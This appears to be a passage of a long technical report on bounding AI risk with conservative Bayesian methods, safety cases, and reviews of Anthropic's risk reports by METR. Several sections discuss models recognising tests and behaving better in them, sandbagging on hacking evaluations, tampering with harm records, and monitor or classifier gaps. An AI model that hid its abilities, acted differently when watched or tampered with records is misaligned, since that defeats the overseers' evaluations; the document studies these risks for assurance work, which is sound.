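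*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) finds the prior least favourable to the safety claim among all priors that meet a few justified constraints. In the basic form, the only constraint is the assessor's confidence θ, before testing, that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineers' target. After n tests without a failure, she wants to claim that the rate is at most p, a looser limit.

Her posterior confidence in the claim is G / (G + B), where G is the total of prior weight times likelihood for rates up to p, and B is the same total for rates above p. The worst prior makes G as small and B as large as possible.

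1. A share θ of the prior lies at or below ε. The likelihood (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, so this share supports the claim least if it all sits at ε.
2. The remaining share, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above p.
3. Among the rates above p, those closest to p are the most likely to produce clean tests. The share 1 − θ therefore sits just above p.

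The worst prior has only two points, and the confidence it gives is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

No prior that honours the commitment gives less. Nobody has to believe in a two-point prior, because its only purpose is to mark the lower limit. For small rates, the number of clean tests needed to reach confidence c is approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. They set p to the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, and the engineering target ε to a hundredth of that. They compare their results with a well-known RAND Corporation calculation that used classical statistics and no prior.

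| Method | Fatality-free miles for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| CBI with θ = 0.9 | 69 million |
| Classical calculation (RAND) | 275 million |
| CBI with θ = 0.1 | 476 million |

RAND's 95 percent confidence means that a car worse than the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a fatality, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that the car meets the limit. The required mileages are equal when θ is about 0.49, so a conservative method can need less testing than a classical one if the assessor starts out fairly confident.

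The result in the first row depends mostly on the prior, however. The 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, and an assessor who began at 95 percent would need no miles. The assessor therefore has to justify θ = 0.9. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving it from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. A developer of a language model would struggle to find an equivalent record.

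Less extreme claims require far fewer tests. When ε is one in 10,000, p is one in 1,000 and θ is 0.9, CBI requires 830 tests without a failure, while the classical calculation requires about 3,000.

In the illustrative attack, the three steps could all succeed with any probability up to 0.1 if their dependence is unknown. Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent confident that the whole chain's success probability is at most 0.001, and testers then run it from end to end 83 times without success. She can then be at least 95 percent confident that the success probability is at most 0.01. Even if it is 0.1 in the remaining cases, the average is at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0145. Multiplying this by 0.05, the upper probability of a loss above $1 billion given success, bounds the probability of such a loss at about 0.0007, compared with 0.005 before the tests. This result needs no assumption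 about how the steps depend on each other because the tests cover all three together.

### The limit that testing can't pass

If the claimed limit p is below ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero after any number of clean tests. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably no higher than ε, which allows a prior that gives no weight to any rate below p. Bayes's rule multiplies prior weight by likelihood, so those rates still have zero weight after the tests.

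The required number of tests, n, also grows quickly as p approaches ε from above, because the formula for n divides by p − ε. With θ = 0.9 and 95 percent confidence, CBI needs more tests than the classical method when p exceeds ε by less than about a third. An assessor who wants a stronger claim has to find evidence for a second prior commitment at a lower rate, since running the same tests for longer won't help.

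Salako and Muhammad apply the same reasoning to the probability that software will complete its next m tasks without failing. They allow any number of prior commitments, each assigning a probability to one interval of failure rates. If no test has failed, the worst prior puts the probability in each interval as close as possible to one critical rate. A much lower rate would make future failures unlikely, and a much higher one would probably have caused a failure in the tests. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and the software has passed 1,000 tests. The worst prior puts the other 10 percent at a rate of about one in 1,200, and the probability of 1,000 more tasks without failure is guaranteed to be at least 0.88. Passing 10,000 tests would raise this bound to 0.90, close to the maximum of 0.905 that the single commitment allows.

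Salako and Muhammad distinguish CBI, which reports only the unfavourable end of the range, from the usual robust analysis, which reports both ends and treats the gap as a measure of how much the prior matters. They also stress that the worst prior for one question is generally not the worst for another.

### What happens after a failure

CBI's advantage over other methods reverses once fatalities occur. The table gives the miles needed for 95 percent confidence, again with θ = 0.9 and the same target.

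| Fatalities, and the claim in fatal events per 100 million miles | Uniform prior | CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fatality, at most 0.412 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 fatalities, at most 0.872 | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

For the case with 43 fatalities, the classical figure is 5.0 billion.

The reason is that Zhao and colleagues also assume that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre can always burst. This assumption has almost no influence on the result when all the tests are clean, because the share θ of the prior then supports the claim least if it is all at ε. After a fatality, it supports the claim least if it is all at 10⁻¹⁵, because a car that safe would almost never have had the accident. The fatality then counts heavily against the whole share.

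The results therefore depend on that lower limit. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² cuts the CBI requirements in the table to about 2.2 billion and 45 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues defend the large figures as serving public safety, and the figures follow from the stated commitments. But an assessor who reports them should also say how much they depend on the lower limit, since few people would think its exact value worth arguing about.

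A fatality during the first 69 million miles would raise the number of miles needed to support the original claim to about 1.56 billion.

### From one version to the next

All these results assume that the system doesn't change. AI developers often update their models, and tests of one version provide no evidence about the next without an assumption that connects the two. A common shortcut is to treat the two versions as the same.

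Zhao and colleagues replace sameness with a weaker commitment: confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. The assessor still has confidence θ that the old version met the target ε. Both judgements are right with probability at least θ + φ − 1, which is the Fréchet lower bound for two claims. If that is zero or less, the guaranteed confidence in the new version is zero. Otherwise the worst prior has three points:

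- with probability θ + φ − 1, both versions have failure rate ε
- with probability 1 − θ, both have a rate just above the limit p
- with probability 1 − φ, the old version is as safe as possible and the new one is just above p

The next table applies the formula to the self-driving example, with θ = 0.9 and 95 percent confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Clean miles by the old version | Clean miles the new version needs if φ = 0.8 | If φ = 0.99 |
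|---|---|---|
| None | 194 million | 79 million |
| 69 million | 177 million | 19 million |
| 1 billion | 167 million | None |
| 10 billion | 258 million | None |
| 100 billion | 1.17 billion | 870 million |

If φ = 1, every mile driven by the old version counts fully for the new one. At φ = 0.8 the old record hardly helps, and the new version needs more than the 69 million miles that the old one needed by itself. It needs more because the assessor never had direct confidence of 0.9 that the new version met the target. Her confidence in the new version comes only through the weaker claim that the update did no harm.

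Zhao and colleagues call the rise at the bottom of the table the "too good to be true" effect. A car with failure rate ε would have about 11 fatal events in 100 billion miles, so a clean record that long suggests that the old version is much safer than ε. But the prior commitments allow most versions that safe to have been followed by a bad update, so the small initial doubt, 1 − φ, dominates the worst case. The rise reflects the limits of what the two commitments can guarantee, and few assessors would actually become less confident after such a record. Evidence for a second, lower quantile of the old version's failure rate would prevent at least part of the rise.

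A steady improvement over past versions is weak support for a high φ. Companies that test self-driving cars report how often a human driver takes over, and that number has tended to fall. Zhao and colleagues advise against extrapolating it for safety decisions, because the latest update could make the car worse and nobody would know until the next failure. The count also includes unnecessary interventions and misses dangers that neither the car nor the driver noticed. Zhao and colleagues consider simulation before release and a library of regression tests (checks that old abilities still work) more promising.

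### When the model may recognise a test

The same theorem covers a move to a new environment, which in the paper is a second city. It can also describe the move from testing to deployment, with the "old" failure rate as the rate in tests, the "new" one as the rate in use, and φ as the confidence that the model fails no more often in use than in tests. This judgement is wrong if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

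Before deployment there is no evidence from use, so the guaranteed confidence cannot exceed (θ + φ − 1) / θ. With θ = 0.9, a reviewer who wants 95 percent confidence in the deployed model must already be at least 95.5 percent confident that it does no worse in use than in tests. If she is less confident than that, additional tests cannot raise the guaranteed confidence to 95 percent.

Suppose she is 99 percent confident of this and 90 percent confident that the failure rate in tests is at most one in 100,000. She wants to claim that the failure rate in use is at most one in 1,000. Her guaranteed confidence in that claim is 95 percent after 1,000 clean tests, 98.8 percent after 10,000, 97 percent after 100,000 and 0.4 percent after a million. It falls so low because a model with a failure rate of one in 100,000 in tests would probably have failed at least once in a million, but a model that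 is almost perfect only in tests would have passed them all.

Evidence from monitored use is much more valuable here. If φ is 0.9, 10,000 clean tests leave the reviewer short of 95 percent, but about 970 clean interactions in actual use would bring the reviewer to that level. Those interactions have to be representative of later use, and someone has to be able to tell whether each one was a failure. People are also exposed to the risk while the evidence is collected.

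A related problem arises even if the model and its environment stay the same, because tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow each test result to depend on the one before. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes them all. Such a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 passes a million tests with probability 0.9999. A system that is ten times safer, but whose tests are independent, does so with probability 0.00005. The more dangerous system is therefore about 22,000 times more likely to produce a clean record. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

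*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor has any initial doubt that the tests are independent, her guaranteed confidence first rises and later falls as failure-free tests accumulate. The paper gives mundane explanations for a suspiciously clean record, such as tests that are easier than real use or a checking procedure that misses failures. Both are plausible for language models, whose outputs are often graded by another model.

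Guaranteed confidence doesn't fall this way if the system might have no faults. If an assessor is 70 percent confident that it has none, and 10 percent confident that test results tend to repeat, her guaranteed confidence keeps rising with clean tests but never exceeds about 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 88 percent. This exception fits a simple shutdown circuit, but hardly a large neural network. In some cases a few isolated failures leave the assessor more confident than a clean record would, because a failure followed by successes shows that one result doesn't determine the next.

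### A range of priors for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges of priors to assess large language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure, for a stated mix of tasks, which software engineers call the *operational profile*.

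The method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. Each subdomain has its own success rate with a Beta prior. All subdomains in a domain share the mean and strength of that prior, so results in one inform the estimates for the others. The shared mean and strength are uncertain, and the analyst gives ranges for the parameters that describe this uncertainty. The method outputs a pair of cumulative curves, like a probability box, for each subdomain, each domain and the model as a whole.

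The team tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two coding and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o's success rate depended heavily on the mix of tasks, since it answered 91 percent of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55 percent on the other. Raising the share of questions from the harder one from 10 to 90 percent would cut its success rate from 0.87 to 0.59, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 would drop only from 0.89 to 0.85. But these accuracies don't match the paper's own curves, in which GPT-4o ranks second of the four overall, so the example is better evidence of how the method works than of which model is more reliable.

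Long runs of success are unlikely at these rates. A model that succeeds 85 percent of the time completes ten tasks in a row with probability 0.20.

Using a range of priors made little difference in the team's simulated tests. With 100 to 1,000 observations per subdomain and the correct task mix, a single uniform prior gave a 90 percent interval of 0.549 to 0.606 for the overall success rate, and HIP-LLM gave 0.545 to 0.610. This is expected, because about 40 percent of tasks fail and priors matter most when failures are rare. For rare failures, HIP-LLM gives weaker guarantees than CBI, because its priors all come from one family of smooth curves, while CBI allows priors of any shape.

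Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next. They had no record of real use, so they based the task mix on the sizes of the benchmarks, which they describe as a stand-in for demonstration only.

### Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

CBI looks for the worst prior, while a related approach keeps one prior and looks for the worst explanation that the data still support. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) seeks a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm might be too high. It considers theories of the world that fit the data equally well, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. The highest harm probability that any of these theories gives is then a safe upper limit.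 A majority vote among the theories doesn't give a safe limit, since the right theory may be in the minority.

Because theories differ in plausibility, the method ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability that any of the remaining theories assigns. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate never falls below the true harm probability, however long the system runs.

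The proof depends on the posterior probability of the true theory not falling too far. The data come from that theory, so the inverse of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. An extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences then shows that the chance of the inverse ever growing by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The observations don't have to be independent. If they are, a simpler rule also works after enough data, which is to use the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

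The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has positive prior probability. It plays a role like that of θ in CBI but is harder to justify, because the list has to contain a correct description of everything relevant to the harm. Setting α also requires a lower bound on that prior probability.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. Intermediate values performed much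 like an ordinary average over all the theories.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was a 10 percent chance of harm per action. Twenty-five actions in a row at that threshold would cause an explosion with probability 0.93, so the threshold for a single action has to depend on how many actions the system will take.

The paper lists several obstacles to practical use. Computing the posterior for realistic theories is very hard, and a neural network that approximates it will make errors that the agent might learn to exploit. There is also no bound yet on how often the guardrail would block harmless actions.

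The analysis also covers a system that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so data cannot favour the first. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering itself as a harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

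## Doubt about the safety argument itself

After 83 clean tests, the probability that one illustrative attack causes a loss above $1 billion was at most about 0.0007. That ceiling holds only if the expert's percentiles are right, the tests resemble real attacks and nobody made a mistake in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that every risk estimate has a condition of this kind. A published figure is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

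P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, and a reviewer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million. If the reviewer doesn't know how large the risk would be if the argument were flawed, P(X given not-A) could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the second term is between 0 and 0.01. The overall risk is then between about one in a million and about 1 percent. These inputs are invented, and the table varies them.

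| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | Anything | 1 in a million to 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | Anything | 1 in a billion to 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | Anything | 1 in a million to 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | At most 1% | 1 in a million to 0.01% |

Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller doesn't lower the upper bound on the risk, because the chance of a flaw in the argument limits how low that bound can go. To lower the bound, the developer needs better grounds for trusting the argument, or some knowledge of the risk if the argument fails.

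In the illustrative attack, the tests cut the calculated ceiling on risk from 0.005 to 0.0007. If there is a 1 percent chance that the whole argument is flawed, they cut it only from 0.015 to 0.011. But if the reviewer can show that the flaw could only be in the loss percentiles, the tests still limit the probability of a successful attack to 0.0145. The risk in the flawed case is then at most 0.0145, and the overall ceiling is about 0.0009. Finding out where an argument could fail may therefore help more than running further tests.

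Doubt about a safety argument matters most when the argument gives a very small probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist speaking in Oxford put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an error in his reasoning is 10³¹ times larger than that, so a judge can learn almost nothing from the figure except that the physicist was very confident.

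### How often arguments turn out to be wrong

Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collect rates from other fields. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model's estimate is that the rate would be 0.1 to 1 percent if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, and from this Ord and colleagues guess that risk analysts make about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Roughly 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, as did about 88 percent of the spreadsheets in real use that were audited.

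These rates measure different things. Most of the journal errors were slips in rounding or copying, which are unlikely to make a catastrophic system look safe. Retractions include fraud but miss flaws that nobody noticed. The figures make a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw plausible for a careful argument, but they don't establish it for any particular argument.

An argument can fail in its theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the calculation:

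P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

With invented values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.999, the chance of a flaw is 6 percent, nearly all of it from the model and the theory. Each kind of failure has happened. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies heat. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out reactions of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

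The closest precedent for a safety case is the safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without visible disasters. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the stated risk.

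The safety argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence. Nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. Experts can evidently overlook a flaw in an important safety argument for years, but a reviewer would be wrong to treat every flawed argument as a sign of danger, because its conclusion may still be true.

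### Does the second term make everything look dangerous?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If a tiny chance of error is enough to cause concern, the method seems to rule out every action. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

That reply works for pencils, but it is incomplete for a reviewer who reports ranges, because her range for the flawed case can run up to 1 whether or not the risks cancel. She should also ask what she would believe if she had never seen the argument. People have dropped pencils countless times without ending the world, so her range for the pencil was never 0 to 1, but she has no such record for a new AI system. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings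 before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, answers the same objection by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true of many published estimates, but they usually cover all AI systems over decades, so a reviewer can't use them as the risk from deploying one model.

Unknown errors can raise a very small risk much more than they can lower it. A risk of one in a million can fall by only one in a million, but it can rise almost to certainty. Other critics say that unknown errors could just as well lower the risk as raise it, and they could if the risk were 40 percent.

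Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument might be wrong, and show that this changes little. In one of their examples, the estimated risk in a report is one in a billion, and allowing for the chance that the report is wrong raises the estimate to one in a million. If there is only a 10 percent chance that this correction is right, the estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

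The most practical remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC, for example, had three layers of argument. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate immediately. If they didn't, known physics implies that they would keep their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have done damage. If they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of dense stars show that they could not consume the Earth quickly. The extra layers protect against a flaw in one argument only to the extent that the others don't share it.

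### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer could track such doubts inside a safety case. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical engineering. The method divides a safety case into *claims* about the system, *evidence* for them, and *arguments* that connect the two. It also records *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case.

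Suppose a developer claims that a model can't hack company networks because it failed a set of hacking tests. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a report that someone has already used the model to break into a company. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as bugs in the tests. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the tests may have worked properly, but the model may have recognised them and deliberately performed below its ability.

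In the first of the assessment's three stages, the developer builds a positive case in which the evidence supports the claims and the claims logically imply the conclusion. This often requires an explicit side-claim, such as that the tests represent real conditions. The developer and outside critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to resolve them. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

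In Assurance 2.0, the weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much it changes confidence in a claim as well as on the resulting confidence. One measure of the change is P(claim given evidence) − P(claim). Evidence that raises confidence from 0.50 to 0.95 scores 0.45, but evidence that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 scores only 0.05. By this measure, the 69 million fatality-free miles in the self-driving example carry little weight. A second piece of evidence adds most if it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim is true. A tenth benchmark much like the other nine adds little because its result is rarely surprising given theirs.

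When the evidence for a claim is strong enough, the logical part of the method treats the claim as true. This makes the reasoning easier to check but leaves out the remaining doubt, which the developer has to count separately.

### A cyber inability argument

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an *inability argument*, in which a system is considered safe because it can't cause the harm, whether or not it has safeguards. They expanded part of an existing template with invented details. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim depends on two others, that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks even without safeguards and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

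The argument about novel attacks claims that the developer will detect any new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, and that no such attack will cost more than $1 billion in that time. The seven-day claim depends on the developer monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown, with a side-claim that these steps follow one another without delay. The evidence for the shutdown is a successful drill. One defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure.

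The support for the $1 billion claim is that no past novel attack caused such a loss within seven days of its detection. This is weak because a future loss could exceed the largest so far, and past attackers did not have the AI system. Barrett and colleagues don't present the fragment as a strong argument, but its explicit side-claims make the weak step easy to find.

One proposal for estimating the probabilities on which the argument rests is a Delphi exercise in which language models play all the experts. Outsiders can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning, which is harder with a panel of people. But repeating it doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and in Lorenz and Fritz's tests the ranges from simulated panels were often too narrow.

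Two methods combine these probabilities into confidence in a higher claim. The *product* method multiplies them as if they were independent, and the *sum of doubts* method uses the Fréchet lower bound. Barrett and colleagues applied both to a fragment with seven components and asked how confident they would need to be in each component to reach 0.95 overall:

- product: 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993
- sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993

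Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3 percent confidence in each component to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. A full safety case has many more components, and if it had seventy, each would need about 99.93 percent. They note that separate lines of argument for the same claim might make the target easier to reach, since the fragment currently needs every component to hold.

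Even 95 percent confidence in the safety claim may be far too low for a high-risk system, because the remaining 5 percent doubt is 50,000 times a risk limit of one in a million. The risk may still be small if the claim is false, but the developer has to show that. If the limit is one in a thousand and the system poses no risk when the claim is true, a developer with 95 percent confidence must also show that the risk is at most 2 percent when the claim is false. Without any evidence about the risk in that case, overall confidence has to reach 99.9 percent, which requires about 99.986 percent in each of the seven components.

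A developer can also change the claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast a bold claim, such as "no cyber risk", with a claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is at most some figure. The bold claim will usually deserve less confidence. In a hypothetical example, a developer might be 95 percent confident that the risk is at most 0.0001, but 99 percent confident that it is at most 0.01. If nothing is known about the risk when the claim is false, the more modest claim gives a lower ceiling on the risk, about 0.02 rather than 0.05.

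### Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk is low

AI companies now publish arguments of this kind about their own models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned AI actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. A *misaligned* model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low".

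Eight main claims support the rating, most of them expressed in words such as "unlikely". To convert these words into bounds, the table uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, where "very unlikely" means at most 10 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent and "likely" at least 66 percent. "Somewhat likely" is treated here as at least 50 percent. These numbers are illustrative and are not Anthropic's own.

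| Anthropic's claim | Probability that the claim fails to protect, on this reading |
|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities are "unlikely" | 0 to 0.33 |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | 0 to 0.10 |
| Catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated | 0 to 0.50 |
| Catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment limited to certain contexts, is "likely" to be mitigated | 0 to 0.34 |
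| Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | No limit without a number for "low" |
| Threat modeling is "sufficient" | No limit without a probability |

For pervasive misalignment, the second and third rows give a ceiling of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 on the probability that a model has this fault and mitigation would fail. Multiplying by 0.33 for covert capabilities would lower the ceiling to about 0.017, but if a model's limited ability to act covertly is one of the reasons to expect mitigation, this would count the same fact twice. The true probability may be far below either figure, but the words don't rule out a risk of a few percent, which few people would call low for a catastrophe.

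Anthropic combines four lines of evidence to reach "very unlikely" in the second row. It rates misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on an alignment assessment, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately harmful training and on a review of how it trained these models. The combined rating is stronger than any single one, which is reasonable if the four lines are separate evidence. If they share a weakness, such as models behaving well because they recognise tests, the safe bound is 0.33, from the strongest single line, instead of 0.10. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

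The claim about threat modeling has a different role, close to that of A in Ord and colleagues' formula, because it amounts to a claim that Anthropic has not overlooked an important route to harm. A 1 percent doubt about it could raise the ceiling by as much as 0.01, however strong the other claims are.

### Why METR agreed with the rating but not the argument

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to Anthropic's alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

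METR doubted the argument but thought that the risk would be low even if it failed, because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This is a legitimate way to limit the second term of the formula, but it makes the bound depend mostly on the premise about capability. If we could say only that dangerous capabilities were "unlikely", the bound would be 0.33 on the illustrative scale, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence about capability than that word conveys.

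Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious weakness, because a test that misaligned models usually pass provides little evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and the assessment finds nothing wrong with 99 percent of aligned models and 80 percent of misaligned ones. A clean result lowers her estimate only to about 8 percent. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

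METR had raised similar doubts before. In its March review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might have known it was being tested. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low". It also identified a route to harm that Anthropic had missed, and a claim of sufficient threat modeling has to rule out such omissions.

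Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automated filter meant to block dangerous requests. Because of this gap, Anthropic raised one of its past risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons. During those months, any safety argument that relied on the filter had a false premise, even if it looked sound.

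A safety argument based on limited capability gets weaker as models improve. The same commentary says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to show the limits of their abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

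METR's October review is also not a fully independent second argument. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a factual error in that version could affect both assessments. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is good evidence about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning but weaker evidence about facts that only Anthropic could check.

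### Numbers or words in a safety case

Many safety engineers would keep numbers out of safety arguments. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantified confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Some doubted that anyone can reduce qualitative evidence to a single reliable number. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed methods for quantifying confidence and found that some gave implausible results. The methods' proponents had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who include probabilities in Assurance 2.0, attach little significance to the absolute value calculated for the top-level claim. They use the numbers to compare versions of an argument and to find the doubts that matter most.

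The argument for using numbers is that a decision-maker eventually has to compare the risk with a limit. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine fixed safety requirements with probabilistic assessment. They doubt that AI developers can yet offer strong guarantees of meeting fixed requirements, because nobody understands how these models work internally well enough. Britain's National Risk Register takes a middle course by sorting threats into categories of likelihood and impact.

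The sceptics are right that a single figure, such as a confidence of 0.95 obtained by multiplying seven guesses, is misleading because it looks like a measurement. Their objection is weaker against a bound, because a reviewer can defend "at most 10 percent" without being able to choose between 2 and 8. The list of defeaters is still needed, since a reader who sees only the bound can't tell which premise to challenge. But if a developer means "at most 10 percent" by "very unlikely", it should say so. A regulator with a limit of one in a thousand could then see that the bound on this premise alone is too loose to show that the limit is met.

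## Checking whether a conservative assumption is conservative

Navaie argues that AI safety research needs "very conservative inference", since some failures would be irreversible. An assumption is conservative for a particular estimate of risk if it can't make that estimate lower than the evidence allows. People often call an assumption conservative because it seems pessimistic, but the same assumption can raise one estimate and lower another. The word therefore has a clear meaning only if the analyst states which estimate she is reporting and what evidence she has.

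The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2002 guidance on reactor accidents defines a conservative model as one that gives a pessimistic estimate "in relation to a specified acceptance criterion", such as the maximum temperature of the metal around the fuel, so whether a model is conservative depends on the figure chosen. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), from Britain's Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, has a weaker definition, under which a conservative approach is one that should give a result on the safe side of the best estimate. In the illustrative attack, an analyst whose best estimate of the probability of a loss above $1 billion is 0.0000005 could then report 0.00005 and call it conservative, although the evidence allows 0.005.

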